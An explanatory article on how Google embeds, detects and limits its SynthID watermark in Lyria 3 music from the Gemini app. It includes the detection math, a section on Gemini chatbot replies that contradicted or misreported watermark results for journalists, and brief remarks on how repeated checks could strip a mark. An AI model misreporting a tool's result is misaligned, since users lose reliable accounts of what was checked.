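# How Google marks, checks and restricts Lyria 3 songs made in the Gemini app

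## What Google launched in February 2026 and why AI songs are marked

Lyria 3 is a music generation model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division. A user describes a song in words, and within seconds the model produces a recording with instruments, singing and lyrics. On 18 February 2026, Google added it in beta to the Gemini app, its AI assistant on the web and on phones.

Every track was 30 seconds long. Users could describe a song in a prompt, or upload a photo or video and have Gemini compose something to fit it. Yawili and Hamed Torres (2026), two Google product managers, wrote in *A new way to express yourself* that the aim was to give people a fun way to express themselves, not to create a musical masterpiece. As an example prompt, they suggested a comical R&B slow jam about a sock looking for its match. Earlier Lyria models needed lyrics from the user, but Lyria 3 generated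 them from the prompt and gave users more control over style, vocals and tempo. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, made the cover art, and users could download the result or share a link to it.

The feature was open to users aged 18 and over, in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese. It reached desktop browsers first and phones over the following days, and paying subscribers got higher limits. Businesses also had it from the first day. Google's *Create custom soundtracks with Lyria 3 in the Gemini app* (2026), a notice to workplace customers, suggests turning a "welcome to the team" email into a track.

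Google put the same model into Dream Track, a YouTube tool that makes soundtracks for Shorts, the platform's short videos. Dream Track was already available in the United States, and Google began extending it to creators in other countries. The tool now comes with rules against imitation, but according to Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno*, it started in November 2023, alongside the first Lyria model, as an experiment with AI clones of the voices of Charlie Puth, T-Pain and other singers.

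Google has disclosed little about how Lyria 3 works. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), identifies the method as latent diffusion but gives no further detail. Latent diffusion systems generally have one network that compresses sound into a short numerical code and another that removes noise from such codes. To make a song, the system starts with a code of pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps, each guided by the text. A decoder then turns the finished code into sound. The result is a new recording rather than a splice of existing ones, although a model can memorise pieces of its training music and reproduce them.

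Google announced three safeguards with the launch. The Gemini app puts SynthID, an inaudible watermark that Google DeepMind developed, into every track. Users can upload an audio file to Gemini and ask whether Google AI made it. To limit imitation, Gemini treats an artist's name in a prompt as broad inspiration for style or mood, and filters compare finished tracks with existing content. Yawili and Hamed Torres conceded that the limits on imitation "might not be foolproof" and invited people to report tracks that violate someone's rights.

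### Who wants AI songs identified

An AI song needs a label more when it reaches strangers than when it is a joke between friends who know where it came from. Someone can upload it to a streaming service under the name of a band that does not exist, and a listener who likes it may look for other albums, concerts or a biography. Some listeners won't mind that the song was made with AI, but others think of a song as something a person meant, and they would want to know before they decide how much to care about it.

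Streaming services have a more practical, financial reason to want AI songs marked. Most of them pay royalties from a shared pool in proportion to plays, so every play of one track slightly reduces what the others earn. Fraudsters exploit this by uploading a large number of tracks and having bots play each one a modest number of times, so that no single track attracts attention. The scheme needs a lot of music, which AI generators have made nearly free to produce. Knowing which songs are AI-made helps a service decide which tracks to check for fraud and whether to recommend or label AI songs. It doesn't prove fraud, because bots can also play human recordings and an AI song can have real fans.

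A watermark helps with only one of rights holders' two complaints, that a generated song sounds very much like a known singer or lifts a known melody. If the file carries a generator's watermark, the singer's label knows which company to write to. Courts have begun to hold these companies responsible for such output. Constantin (2026), in *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*, reports that a Munich court ruled on 31 July against Suno, a rival music generator, over memorised works and infringing songs.

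The other complaint is about training. A watermark does not help with this because it cannot be used to identify the recordings a model learned from. In March 2026 a group of independent musicians and songwriters sued Google, alleging that it had copied "at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music" from YouTube to train Lyria 3, according to Music Business Worldwide. Google asked the court in June to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the musicians had licensed their recordings to YouTube and its affiliates by uploading them. Google has never specified which music it used.

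The mark can also matter to people who make songs with these tools. PPC Land's *Google’s Lyria 3.5 puts full-length AI songs in Gemini and the API* calls the inaudible marker the most important detail for anyone who publishes the output commercially in Europe.

### Four ways to identify a song

Suppose somebody makes the sock song in Gemini, downloads it, converts it to another format and posts it online without comment. A stranger who finds the file can check four kinds of evidence about its origin.

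Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the sound, such as a title, a date or the name of the software. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata. Content Credentials, which follow an industry standard called C2PA, add a cryptographic signature that makes later tampering detectable. Intact signed metadata can show who vouches for the file and what they recorded about its origin and edits. But removing metadata takes no skill, many file conversions drop it by accident, and a recording made through a loudspeaker never had it.

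A watermark is a signal hidden in the audio that listeners cannot hear but matching software can detect. Because it is part of the audio, it may survive the conversion that wiped the metadata. Finding one shows that at least some of the audio came from a system that embeds that watermark. If the software finds none, the song may still be AI-generated, because the generator may not have embedded that watermark or editing may have destroyed it.

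An audio fingerprint is a compact summary of a recording that software computes from the sound and compares with a catalogue of known recordings. It doesn't require a hidden signal or any other preparation of the file. A match shows that the file contains a particular recording from the catalogue, but not how that recording was made. The sock song is new, so it matches nothing, and a teenage band's first demo wouldn't match anything either. If somebody later registers the sock song, copies of it will match, but the match won't show whether a machine sang it.

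An AI-music classifier is software that uses traces in the sound to estimate whether a song is AI-generated. Developers train it on many AI-made and human-made songs until it can separate the two. It needs no watermark and no cooperation from the company behind the generator, so it is the only one of the four that can check any song. It can show that a song resembles the AI music in its training examples, but cannot prove where the song came from. It will wrongly flag some human recordings and miss some AI songs, and songs from a new generator may get past it if their traces are unfamiliar.

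The SynthID watermark identifies music made with Google's AI, not AI music in general. In the launch post, Yawili and Hamed Torres accurately described it as a watermark for identifying "Google AI-generated content". The product page, Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3*, describes it more loosely as a way to detect whether music "has been created or edited using AI". If Gemini finds the watermark in the sock song, Google's AI made it. If Gemini finds nothing, the song may still come from a generator that does not use SynthID, and a classifier would be the better tool to try next.

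### Later releases, up to December 2026

Google moved quickly from clips to full songs:

- On 18 February Google launched Lyria 3 in the Gemini app, with 30-second tracks.
- On 25 March it added Lyria 3 Pro, which makes tracks of up to three minutes and accepts instructions about intros, verses, choruses and bridges. Google's *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro* (2026) gives the date. Paying subscribers got it first in the Gemini app, and Google also offered it to developers and in several other products.
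- On 9 April Google opened the longer tracks to more users, as it announced in Google's *Expanding access to longer musical tracks in the Gemini app* (2026).
- On 29 July it released Lyria 3.5 in Flow Music, its website for making songs. Google (2026) promised more natural melodies, better lyrics and more expressive vocals.
- On 4 September it brought Lyria 3.5 to the Gemini app, for all users worldwide, and to the Gemini API, through which outside developers build the model into their own products. The announcement is Google's *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026).

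Lyria 3.5 still appears to be the newest version as of early December 2026. *2026年10月版「Google AI Updates」最新AIニュース* (石井, 2026), a summary of Google's round-up of its October news, lists no new music model. It does list the worldwide release of SynthID Detector, Google's website for checking files for the watermark.

The change in length matters for the safeguards because a three-minute track is as long as an ordinary pop song and can go straight to a streaming service. A 30-second clip is better suited to a birthday greeting. Google also has a new way to reach musicians who release songs on streaming services. Music Business Worldwide reports in the same article that the music company Believe agreed in May to offer Flow Music to its artists, including those who use TuneCore, its service for musicians who release their own work.

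Google restated the watermark and the limits on imitation for Lyria 3 Pro. According to Google's *Lyria 3 Pro*, all outputs of Lyria 3 and Lyria 3 Pro carry the SynthID watermark, a creator's name in a prompt serves only as broad inspiration, and filters compare outputs with existing content.

Google documented its commitments less consistently for Lyria 3.5. Music Business Worldwide noted that the July announcement mentioned neither SynthID nor copyright, and the September one also covers only sound and features. The Gemini app's music page, Google's *Lyria 3.5*, does promise a watermark in every track and the option to check a file, in almost the same words as in February. Google's developer documentation, *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*, extends the watermark to all audio from the API. It also states that safety filters block prompts for a specific artist's voice or for copyrighted lyrics.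 As written, this is stricter than the February rule, which treated an artist's name as inspiration.

Neither of those pages mentions the filter that compares finished tracks with existing content. The model card doesn't settle whether Lyria 3.5 has it either. The card covers "Lyria 3 and subsequent versions" and lists safety filtering and SynthID among the precautions, but Google last updated it in March, four months before Lyria 3.5 came out. So for the new model, Google has committed in writing to the watermark and the file check, and to a block on certain prompts in the API. The output filter is probably still there, since dropping it during a copyright lawsuit would be strange, but that is a guess, and Google hasn't confirmed it in these documents.

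## How the SynthID watermark is put into a song

When Google announced its first Lyria model in November 2023, it promised to watermark the music and outlined how the mark is added to the sound. Its later pages add little detail, and Google has described its image watermark far more fully than its audio watermark. Published research shows what a system of this kind has to do at each step.

### From waveform to spectrogram and back

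A digital recording is a list of numbers called a waveform. Each number gives the height of the sound wave at one instant, and CD-quality sound uses 44,100 of them per second. A loudspeaker can play the sound from the waveform alone, but it's awkward to hide something from a listener there because no single number corresponds to a pitch or a loudness.

SynthID first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, according to Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023). Software computes a spectrogram by cutting the waveform into overlapping frames, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measuring how strong each frequency is in each frame. The result is a picture with time along one side and frequency along the other. A held flute note appears as a horizontal line with fainter lines above it, and a snare hit appears as a vertical smear.

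Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, an undated page on the whole watermark family, gives the fullest official account of the other steps. SynthID adds the watermark to the spectrogram, then converts the spectrogram back into a waveform. During this conversion, it "leverages audio properties" to keep the watermark inaudible. Google DeepMind does not say on the page which properties it means, what the watermark looks like or how strong it is.

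Turning the picture back into a waveform is difficult because the picture records only the strength of each frequency. The waveform also depends on phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle when the frame begins. Software that no longer has the phase must guess it, and bad guesses audibly damage the music. *SyncGuard* (2025), an academic watermark that follows the same three steps, avoids the problem by changing only the strengths and reusing the original recording's phase. Google may well do the same, since it has the original waveform when it marks the song, but it has not said so.

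Google seems to add the watermark to finished audio rather than during the diffusion process that creates the song, since SynthID needs a waveform to convert. Google DeepMind's Lyria 3 model card also lists SynthID as a "product-level" measure, alongside safety filtering and separate from the measures taken during training.

*Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals* (Kirovski and Malvar, 2003) described a Microsoft Research system that split music into frequencies, changed their strengths slightly and rebuilt the waveform with the original phase. SynthID also marks a song through its spectrogram, so this part of the method was already twenty years old when Google DeepMind called the method "unlike anything that exists today" in 2023. That description may be true of the mark itself.

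### Why listeners don't hear the mark

The phrase "audio properties" probably refers to masking, in which a loud sound hides a quiet one. Someone who can just hear a cat scratching at 10 decibels in a quiet room may not hear it over a vacuum cleaner until it reaches 26 decibels. Masking is strongest when the two sounds are close in frequency, so a crashing cymbal hides a faint hiss much better than a bass guitar does. The sounds don't have to overlap, since a drum hit also hides quiet sounds for a moment after it and, very briefly, before it.

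A spectrogram shows where the music is loud, and so where a small change is likely to go unnoticed. A watermark can therefore be stronger under a full chorus than under a single fading note. *XAttnMark*, another academic system, uses this idea to train a neural network. It estimates how much the music in each region of the spectrogram would mask a change, and weights the penalty for changing that region accordingly.

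But a watermark can't rely only on sounds that nobody hears. MP3 compression also exploits masking, discarding inaudible detail to save space, and would remove a mark hidden entirely in that detail. Kirovski and Malvar had their detector read only the audible frequencies because noise and attacks damage the inaudible ones much more easily. The mark therefore has to be a change to the audible parts of the music that is too small for people to notice.

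Kirovski and Malvar typically raised or lowered each strength by 0.5 to 2.5 decibels. A rise of 0.5 decibels increases the strength by about 6%, and a rise of 2.5 decibels increases it by about a third. They marked only frequencies between 200 hertz and 2 kilohertz, where much of a melody lies. At one setting in their range, trained listeners could not tell marked from unmarked music in a test set that included pop, jazz, classical and solo instruments.

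Kirovski and Malvar had trouble with sudden sounds after silence. If a frame begins quietly and ends with a loud note, a change to one of its frequencies spreads over the whole frame, so a faint noise becomes audible before the note. Their software recognised such frames and left them unmarked, which leaves fewer places for a mark in a slow piano piece full of pauses than in a dense rock song.

### A textbook example

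The example below shows how software can find a signal that listeners can't hear. It uses a simplified scheme related to Kirovski and Malvar's. It is not Google's method.

A watermarking program could take N values from a song's spectrogram and subtract their average, so that they scatter around zero. Their typical size is their standard deviation, σ. The program would then use a secret key to generate N signs, each +1 or −1, that look like a series of coin flips. It would add 5% of σ to every value whose sign is +1 and subtract 5% of σ from every value whose sign is −1. The mark would then be about 26 decibels weaker than the values that carry it.

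The detector needs the pattern but not the original song. It multiplies each value y in the file by the matching sign w, adds up the products and scales the total:

score = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N y_N) / (σ√N)

In an unmarked song, the music is unrelated to the pattern, so about half of the products are positive and half are negative, and they mostly cancel. The score is near 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

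In a marked song, the music still cancels, but the mark adds up. The marking step added a small amount where the sign was +1 and subtracted it where the sign was −1, so multiplying by the same signs makes all N of the mark's contributions positive. They sum to 0.05σN, which after scaling raises the average score to 0.05√N.

With 10,000 values, a marked song scores 5 on average. If the detector reports a watermark whenever the score is above 3.09, it will wrongly flag about one unmarked song in a thousand, a false positive rate of 0.1%. The scores of marked songs have the same standard deviation of 1, so the detector will catch about 97% of marked songs.

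If somebody posts only a quarter of the song, the mark in that clip is undamaged, but the detector has only 2,500 values to add up. The average score falls to 2.5, which is below the threshold, and the detector catches only about 28% of marked clips.

| Values checked | Average score if marked | Marked files caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 97% |
| 5,000 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 2,500 | 2.5 | 28% |
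| 1,000 | 1.6 | 7% |

The watermark is harder to detect in short clips because the detector's score grows with the square root of the length. A file with 40,000 values would average 10, and the detector would almost never miss it. Doubling the strength of the mark brings the quarter-length clip's average score back to 5, but the mark is then 6 decibels louder and listeners are more likely to notice it. Lowering the threshold to 2.33 instead raises the share of these clips caught from 28% to 57%, but ten times as many unmarked songs set off the detector.

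In Kirovski and Malvar's audio watermarking system, one complete watermark lasted between 11 and 22 seconds, and the chance of error fell exponentially as the mark got longer. At that length, one of the original 30-second Lyria 3 tracks has room for one or two complete marks, and a three-minute Lyria 3 Pro track for eight or more. Google's watermark may need much less time. Still, Google says SynthID can scan a track at different points to help determine which parts came from Lyria. Each part then has to supply enough evidence by itself, and locating AI-made passages more precisely leaves the detector less sound for each decision.

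The example also works only if the pattern lines up with the song. If somebody plays the track slightly faster, every value moves and the detector multiplies it by the wrong sign. To deal with this, Kirovski and Malvar repeated each sign over a small block of the spectrogram and read only the centre of the block. Their detector also tried the pattern at various speeds and pitches, and their reference version ran 40 tests at each point in the song. Each extra test is another chance for an unmarked song to score high by accident, so a detector that runs many tests needs a higher threshold.

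The pattern has to stay secret because anyone who knows it can subtract it from a marked song, or add it to a human recording to make the recording look AI-generated.

A pattern can also carry a message. If the software reverses every sign in one stretch of the song, that stretch's score changes from positive to negative but keeps its size, so a positive score can stand for a 1 and a negative score for a 0. Kirovski and Malvar's system carried 0.5 to 1 bit per second this way. At that rate, a 30-second track would hold at most about 30 bits, roughly enough for a serial number.

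Researchers still use patterns of this kind. *MelShield* (2026), a watermark for synthetic speech, assigns a secret pattern of +1s and −1s to each bit of the message and layers the patterns in the middle frequencies. Its encoder stores a compact copy of the original spectrogram for later verification. A public checker for songs can't easily rely on such a copy, because it has only the uploaded file.

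### How a neural network can learn the mark

In the textbook example, a person decides what the pattern looks like, how strong it is and where it goes. SynthID uses deep learning for much of this. Engineers specify what the watermark should achieve, and training finds changes to the audio that achieve it.

DeepMind published an audio version of this idea three years before the first Lyria model. *Towards transformation-resilient provenance detection of digital media* (Hayes, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) describes a single neural network trained to tell marked from unmarked speech using a mel-spectrogram, a spectrogram whose frequency scale roughly follows human hearing. To mark a recording, the software calculated which tiny changes to the waveform would push the network's output furthest towards "marked", and made those changes in five small steps. Attackers use almost the same calculation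 to fool image classifiers, but here it makes the marked recording easier for the network to detect. During training, the researchers distorted the recordings with noise, pitch shifts and gaps of silence, so that the network came to rely on marks that survive these distortions.

In their test, the network detected the mark in all 200 marked recordings, although marking had changed no value in any waveform by more than 0.04% of the full range. About 2,000 people rated the sound quality from 1 to 5, giving marked speech an average of 4.530 and unmarked speech 4.595. In a separate side-by-side comparison, over 80% of participants rated the quality of the two versions the same. When the researchers allowed changes twelve times as large, a faint background noise became audible.

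Two of the researchers, Jamie Hayes and Pushmeet Kohli, are among the nine people whom Google DeepMind later credited with SynthID for audio, so SynthID's audio watermark plausibly developed from the 2020 system. But that system's audio tests used speech clips of one to ten seconds, not music, and it wrote the mark directly into the waveform, whereas Google said in 2023 that SynthID adds the mark to the spectrogram. The 2020 mark also carried no message, so the system could only detect whether a mark was there.

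*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) is the closest Google has come to publishing a full design. The paper describes the watermark that Google puts on its AI-generated images. Six of the nine people credited with the audio version are core contributors to the paper.

The image system has two neural networks. An encoder takes a finished picture and returns a nearly identical one with a mark in it. A decoder takes any picture and returns a score for whether the mark is present. Gowal and colleagues state the goal of training as a formula, which in slightly shortened form is:

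minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), while d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f is the encoder and g is the decoder. τ is a random edit, such as a crop or a change of brightness, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for failing to detect the watermark in an edited, marked picture, and the second penalises it for detecting one in an edited picture that has none. The condition at the end limits the visible difference d introduced by the encoder to a small amount ε. The same formula would describe a learned audio watermark if x were a spectrogram and d measured audible difference.

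The encoder produces a different mark for each image instead of using a single fixed pattern. Gowal and colleagues added training penalties so that an attacker who isolates the mark from one image can't simply paste it onto another.

Google's team chose to add the mark after generation mainly for practical reasons. One encoder can serve all of Google's current and future models, and one decoder can check all their output. A watermark built into the generation process would tie the detector to a particular model, so Google would have to run more detectors as it released more models. The drawbacks are some loss of quality, since the encoder always changes the finished work, and some extra computing time. For audio, the team notes, generation and marking can run largely in parallel. This is one of the paper's few remarks about sound, and it is consistent with SynthID marking Lyria's songs after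 the model has generated the audio.

Gowal and colleagues also separated detection from reading the payload, the message that the mark carries. Their decoder gives one score for the presence of a mark and a separate score for each bit of the message, so it can detect a marked picture even when the message is too damaged to read. When they combined several edits at their harshest settings, the decoder got 89.46% of the bits right, which leaves about 14 wrong in a message of 136 bits. The presence score still detected 98.06% of the marked pictures, compared with about 92% when they detected the mark by counting correct bits.

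The system decides how high a score must be by comparing it with the decoder's scores for calibration files, which are known to be marked or unmarked and were not used in training. It does not rely on a bell curve, as the textbook example did with its threshold of 3.09. Suppose the calibration set has 999 unmarked files. If a new file scores higher than all of them, the system puts the chance of such a score from an unmarked file at 1 in 1,000. If four of them score at least as high as the new file, the figure is 5 in 1,000. The system also compares the new file with the marked files, so it can withhold a verdict when the evidence is unclear.

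The method's accuracy depends on how closely the calibration files resemble the files people later check. This could matter a good deal for music, because Kirovski and Malvar found that quiet recordings with strong, sustained notes, such as piano or saxophone solos, often caused false alarms in a simple detector. A calibration set made up mostly of pop songs would give too low an estimate of the false alarm rate for such recordings.

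In the main test, Gowal and colleagues used SynthID-O, a variant Google offers to partner companies. It hides 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. They applied 30 kinds of edit to 10,000 photographs, including rotation, compression, noise and overlaid text, and set the detection threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%. With each edit at its harshest, the decoder detected 99.72% of the marked pictures, compared with 83.37% for the next best system, Meta's WAM. With edits of random strength, SynthID-O detected 99.98%.

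These results are for images and include no detection rate for songs. Gowal and colleagues write that their conclusions about deployment, constraints and possible attacks carry over to audio, but that claim covers engineering lessons, not the percentages. Even for images, the figures describe the partners' variant, not the version Google uses on its own pictures. Songs also present a difficulty that single pictures don't, because the evidence in a song is spread over time and people often share only a few seconds of it.

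Google can update the decoder at any time, but it can't change the marks in Lyria songs that people have already downloaded. If it improves the audio encoder, its detectors will have to keep recognising the older marks, because people may keep their songs for years.

### What Google has not published about the audio watermark

Google had watermarked 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, reports. Its public explanation of the method has become shorter in the meantime. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the product page as it stood in November 2026, no longer describes the steps from waveform to spectrogram and back. Four things that an outsider would need in order to judge the audio watermark remain undisclosed:

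- The design of the networks. Google has not said what kind of encoder and decoder it uses for sound, which frequencies carry the mark, or what happens to the phase.
- The payload. It is unknown whether the audio mark carries a message and how long the message is. A payload could allow a detector to tell a Lyria song from the output of another company that uses SynthID, which is one of the jobs it does for images. At the speed of Kirovski and Malvar's system, a 136-bit message would take between two and five minutes of music, so the image figure can't simply be assumed for a 30-second track.
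- The minimum clip length. Google says that SynthID can check different points of a track, but not how many seconds it needs at each point.
- The error rates. Google has given neither a true positive rate nor a false positive rate for audio, whether for untouched files or for edited ones.

Google has a reasonable case for keeping the design secret. Gowal and colleagues explain that attacks become easier as attackers learn more about the networks, and that Google aims to make attacks too expensive to carry out at scale. Publishing the error rates, however, seems unlikely to help an attacker much. Google has already published detailed error rates for an image watermark, and a musician whose own recording is flagged as AI-made would have good reason to ask for the audio watermark's error rates.

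### Whether downloaded songs also carry Content Credentials

Signed metadata could provide information that the watermark may lack, such as a readable record of the tool that made the file. Google attaches signed metadata called Content Credentials to some of its AI output. Whether it does so for Lyria songs seems to depend on where the user makes them.

Businesses and developers who use Lyria 3 through Google Cloud probably get Content Credentials in their files. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Content Credentials* page listed the preview versions of Lyria 3 (for clips) and Lyria 3 Pro among the models that support the standard. Files from the listed models carry a signature from Google LLC, with "Google Media Processing Services" recorded as the app or device. According to the page, Google automatically signs any media file made with a supported model, and audio files can have Content Credentials.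 A little doubt remains because the sentence introducing the list mentions only "images or videos", though Google may have written it before adding the music models.

Google has not clearly promised to add signed metadata to songs downloaded from the Gemini app. When Yawili and Hamed Torres explained in February how to identify the app's tracks, they described SynthID, as does Google's music page for the app. *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* announced signed metadata for images from Nano Banana Pro, a version of Google's image generator, in both the Gemini app and Google Cloud, and said Google hoped to extend it to more products. Google may have since added it to songs without announcing it. Anyone with a downloaded song can check by opening it on the Content Credentials website, where a signature from Google would confirm that the file has signed metadata.

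Credentials can fail even when nobody removes them. Google Cloud warns that a file fails verification after any edit in software that doesn't support the standard. For example, trimming two seconds of silence from the start of a song in an ordinary audio editor would make verification fail.

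## How to check a song, and what the answer proves

Google keeps secret how to read its SynthID watermark, so anyone checking a song for it has to upload the song to a checker run by Google or one of its partners. For a Lyria song, the main choices are the Gemini app and the SynthID Detector website.

### Checking a file in the Gemini app

The stranger who found the sock song online can check it by saving it as an MP3, signing in to Gemini, attaching the file to a chat and asking whether Google AI created or edited it. Gemini looks for the watermark and replies.

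Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists the limits on these checks. Users need a personal account or a qualifying workplace account. They can check one file at a time, of up to 100 MB, and an audio file has to be less than an hour long. They get about 10 audio checks in any 24 hours, covering up to three hours of sound. An ordinary song is well within the file limits, since three minutes of uncompressed CD-quality sound take up about 32 MB. But someone checking every song on a 12-track album would have to leave about two for the next day.

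Google lists three possible outcomes. If Gemini finds the watermark, Google's AI created or edited all or part of the file. If it finds none, Google's AI did not create or edit the file, although another company's AI might have. Sometimes the result is unclear, for instance when the content is too simple to hold a watermark or the AI edit was too small to leave a detectable one.

The second explanation is too strong, because Google says further down the same page that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. If somebody has edited the sock song heavily enough to destroy its watermark, a user who trusts the explanation will wrongly conclude that Google's AI was not involved. The result shows only that Gemini found no Google watermark in that copy.

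These explanations mention only "the image or video", although the page also covers audio, and they presumably apply to songs too. A drawing of a plain circle might have too little detail for a watermark. The musical equivalent might be near-silence or a single held tone, but Google gives no musical example. Gemini states which parts of a video contain the mark, but Google doesn't promise this for audio. Google's other tips for spotting AI content, such as looking for odd hands and shadows, don't help with songs.

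Gemini also looks for Content Credentials, which are signed metadata in some files. This check works on the web and in the Android app, and Google plans to add it to the iPhone app. If the credentials are intact, Gemini summarises what they record, including any use of AI. It accepts only version 2.2 or later of the format, from products on an official list, and cannot read credentials stored outside the file. Lyria songs from Google Cloud may well have credentials that Gemini can read, but a lack of credentials means very little for songs from the Gemini app.

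### A watermark reading and a chatbot's guess

Gemini's reply can include more than the watermark result. When Google added audio checks in February, it said Gemini would "check for SynthID and use its own reasoning", as Mixmag quotes it. Google had described image checks in nearly the same words, and there the reasoning was meant to give users more context.

The watermark result and Gemini's own reasoning are different kinds of evidence. A watermark detector makes mistakes, but Google can measure how often. Gemini is a language model, and its reasoning may draw on anything in the chat, including the file's name and earlier messages. For example, it might reply that a person probably made the song because the singer's breathing sounds natural. That would be a guess with no known error rate. It could still appear in the same paragraph as the watermark result and sound just as confident.

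A broad question can make this worse. Google suggests asking whether Google AI created the file, but it also suggests asking "Is this AI-generated?", which Gemini can't answer from a missing watermark. If Gemini finds no watermark and still offers an opinion, that opinion must come from credentials or guesswork.

Gemini has given journalists contradictory answers about the same picture. In January, The Intercept (2026) used it to check a photograph the White House had posted of an activist who appeared to be sobbing under arrest. Gemini first answered that Google's AI had been involved. In a second test it answered that the picture was authentic, and in a third that Google's AI had not made it. The White House didn't dispute that the picture was doctored.

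*Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes a similar problem that Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, had in July. Gemini first reported a SynthID watermark in a video, then contradicted this when the fact-checkers asked about the same file again. Schenk concluded that Gemini appeared to mix up results within a chat, and that under certain conditions it consistently gave both false positives and false negatives.

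A conventional watermark detector should return the same score every time it reads the same file, so the contradictions probably come from the chatbot, which may have answered without running the detector or misreported its result. Google may have fixed some of this since.

Chatbots are also unreliable when they rely only on their own judgement. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several of them about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in the first five months. In one case, most of the models it asked described an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real. This is a reason to distrust the "own reasoning" part of a reply, although it was not a test of SynthID.

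All three examples involve pictures or video. Nobody seems to have published a similar test with songs, so it's unknown how often Gemini misreports an audio watermark. It probably makes similar mistakes with songs, since the same chatbot writes the replies. A cautious user can start a new chat for each song, ask only whether it contains a SynthID watermark, and ignore any comments about how human the singing sounds.

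### How the checks reached the public

Google began watermarking Lyria's music in November 2023, but for more than two years most people had no way to check for the watermark. In May 2025 Google introduced an early version of SynthID Detector for selected testers. ITdaily's *Google launches SynthID detector for recognizing AI-generated content* reports that they were journalists, media professionals and researchers, and that others could join a waiting list. Unlike the public website, that version also checked text.

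The public could first run checks in the Gemini app. Google added image checks in November 2025, according to PetaPixel's *You Can Now Ask Google Gemini Whether an Image is AI-Generated* (2025). It added video checks in December and audio checks in February 2026, when it launched Lyria 3.

Google also added checks to its search engine and Chrome browser. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, dates the spread of these checks across Gemini, Chrome and Search to "late 2025 into 2026". Google DeepMind now lists all three as places to check an image, a video or an audio clip.

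Android Authority reports that upcoming changes to song search in the Google app may let a phone look for SynthID by itself. Song search identifies music playing nearby, so a listener in a café might be able to check a song without having the file. For this to work, the watermark would have to survive the café's loudspeakers and background noise.

By 19 May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, and people had used the checks in the Gemini app 50 million times (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). By October, the totals had risen to more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). The checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome were by then handling more than a million requests a day.

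The amount of marked audio quadrupled in less than five months. The additional 180,000 years would equal more than 30 billion three-minute songs, so most of this audio is probably something else, such as synthetic speech. The number of requests also covers all media. It shows that people use the checks, but not how many are checking music or how often the answers are right.

### The public SynthID Detector

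SynthID Detector avoids the chatbot problem by giving a fixed result instead of a written opinion. It opened to everyone, in English, on 7 October 2026. The announcement, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), has that date, and *Google's AI content detector now available to the public* (Kitson, 2026) quotes its statement that the tool was available "starting today". Rijo, citing TechCrunch, gives the date as Tuesday 6 October.

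The website is free but requires an account with Google, Apple or OpenAI. In *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, Simons (2026) describes asking Google whether people could log in another way or check files without logging in. A representative replied that those three accounts were the only option.

For audio, the site accepts WAV, MP3, OGG, FLAC, AAC and M4A files. It returns one of two results, which Rijo describes from the site's list of frequently asked questions:

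- "Watermark detected" means that the signal is present and that an AI model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file.
- "Watermark not detected" means that the site found no confident signal. Google adds that this does not entirely rule out AI generation or manipulation.

This account of a negative result is more careful than the one on Gemini's help page. Google also warns that, in very rare cases, the site can report a watermark in a file that never had one. It advises people to upload the best-quality copy they have and look for other evidence before making a decision.

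Unlike Gemini, the site has no "unclear" result. It reports only high-confidence signals, so a borderline song presumably comes back as "not detected". That protects musicians from accusations based on weak evidence, but it also means that a song marked "not detected" may have fallen just short of detection.

When the site finds a mark in a song, it flags the segments that contain it. This is useful because musicians may use Lyria for only part of a track. If a band adds a 20-second Lyria introduction to a song it recorded itself, the site should flag only the introduction. A single verdict for the file would make the whole song look AI-generated.

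Even with the segments, the result does not show whether Google AI generated the audio or edited it. Constantin points out that Google's sample result describes the file as "made or edited with Google AI" and includes a warning that the file may have changed since. A flag on the band's chorus could mean that Lyria composed it, or that somebody ran a human recording through one of Google's AI tools. The result also does not identify who did it or show whether they had the right to.

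Google limits how many files a person can check each day and bans bulk checking by software. The ban makes sense as a defence against people who want to remove the watermark. With unlimited checks, somebody could alter a song slightly, upload it, see whether the watermark was still detectable, and repeat until it wasn't. Software could do this thousands of times overnight. The ban also means that a record label can't use the website to scan its catalogue, and a streaming service can't use it to screen new uploads.

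Google deletes an uploaded file after returning the result, but keeps a compact signature of it for 24 hours. The signature could help Google notice when someone repeatedly uploads the same song with small changes, though it may have another purpose. This policy matters mainly to musicians checking unreleased work.

### Whose watermarks each tool can read

Other companies now put SynthID, Google's watermark, in their own output. The Gemini app recognises only Google's marks, while SynthID Detector also recognises those of OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. Google has promised support for Apple "soon". OpenAI's public checker recognises only OpenAI's marks.

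| Tool | Whose SynthID marks it reads | Limits for audio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini app | Google | Under 1 hour and up to 100 MB; about 10 files in 24 hours |
| SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | Six file formats; a daily limit |
| OpenAI's checker | OpenAI | Up to 60 seconds and 50 MiB when used through its API |

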